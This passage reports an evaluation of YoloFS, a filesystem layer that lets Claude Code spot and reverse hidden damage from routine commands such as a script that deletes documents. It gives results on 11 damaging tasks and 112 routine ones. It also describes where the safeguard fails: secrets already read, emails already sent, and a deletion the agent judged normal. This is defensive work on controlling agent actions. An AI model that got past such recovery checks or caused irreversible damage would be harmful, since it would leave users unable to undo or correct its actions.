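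The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a formatting script that also deleted documents. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With it, Claude Code detected and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and the success rates were almost the same. The researchers designed the damaging tasks themselves and kept each project to at most 41 lines of code. Damage would be harder to spot in a large project.

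The three failures again result from missing information about what the user wants. In one, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but assumed it was a normal part of the process. The deletion might be normal for one user and disastrous for another, but the list of changed files would be the same for both.

YoloFS can't reverse everything either. Once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so the system can ask the user before the agent opens sensitive files. A filesystem also can't recall an email the agent has sent.
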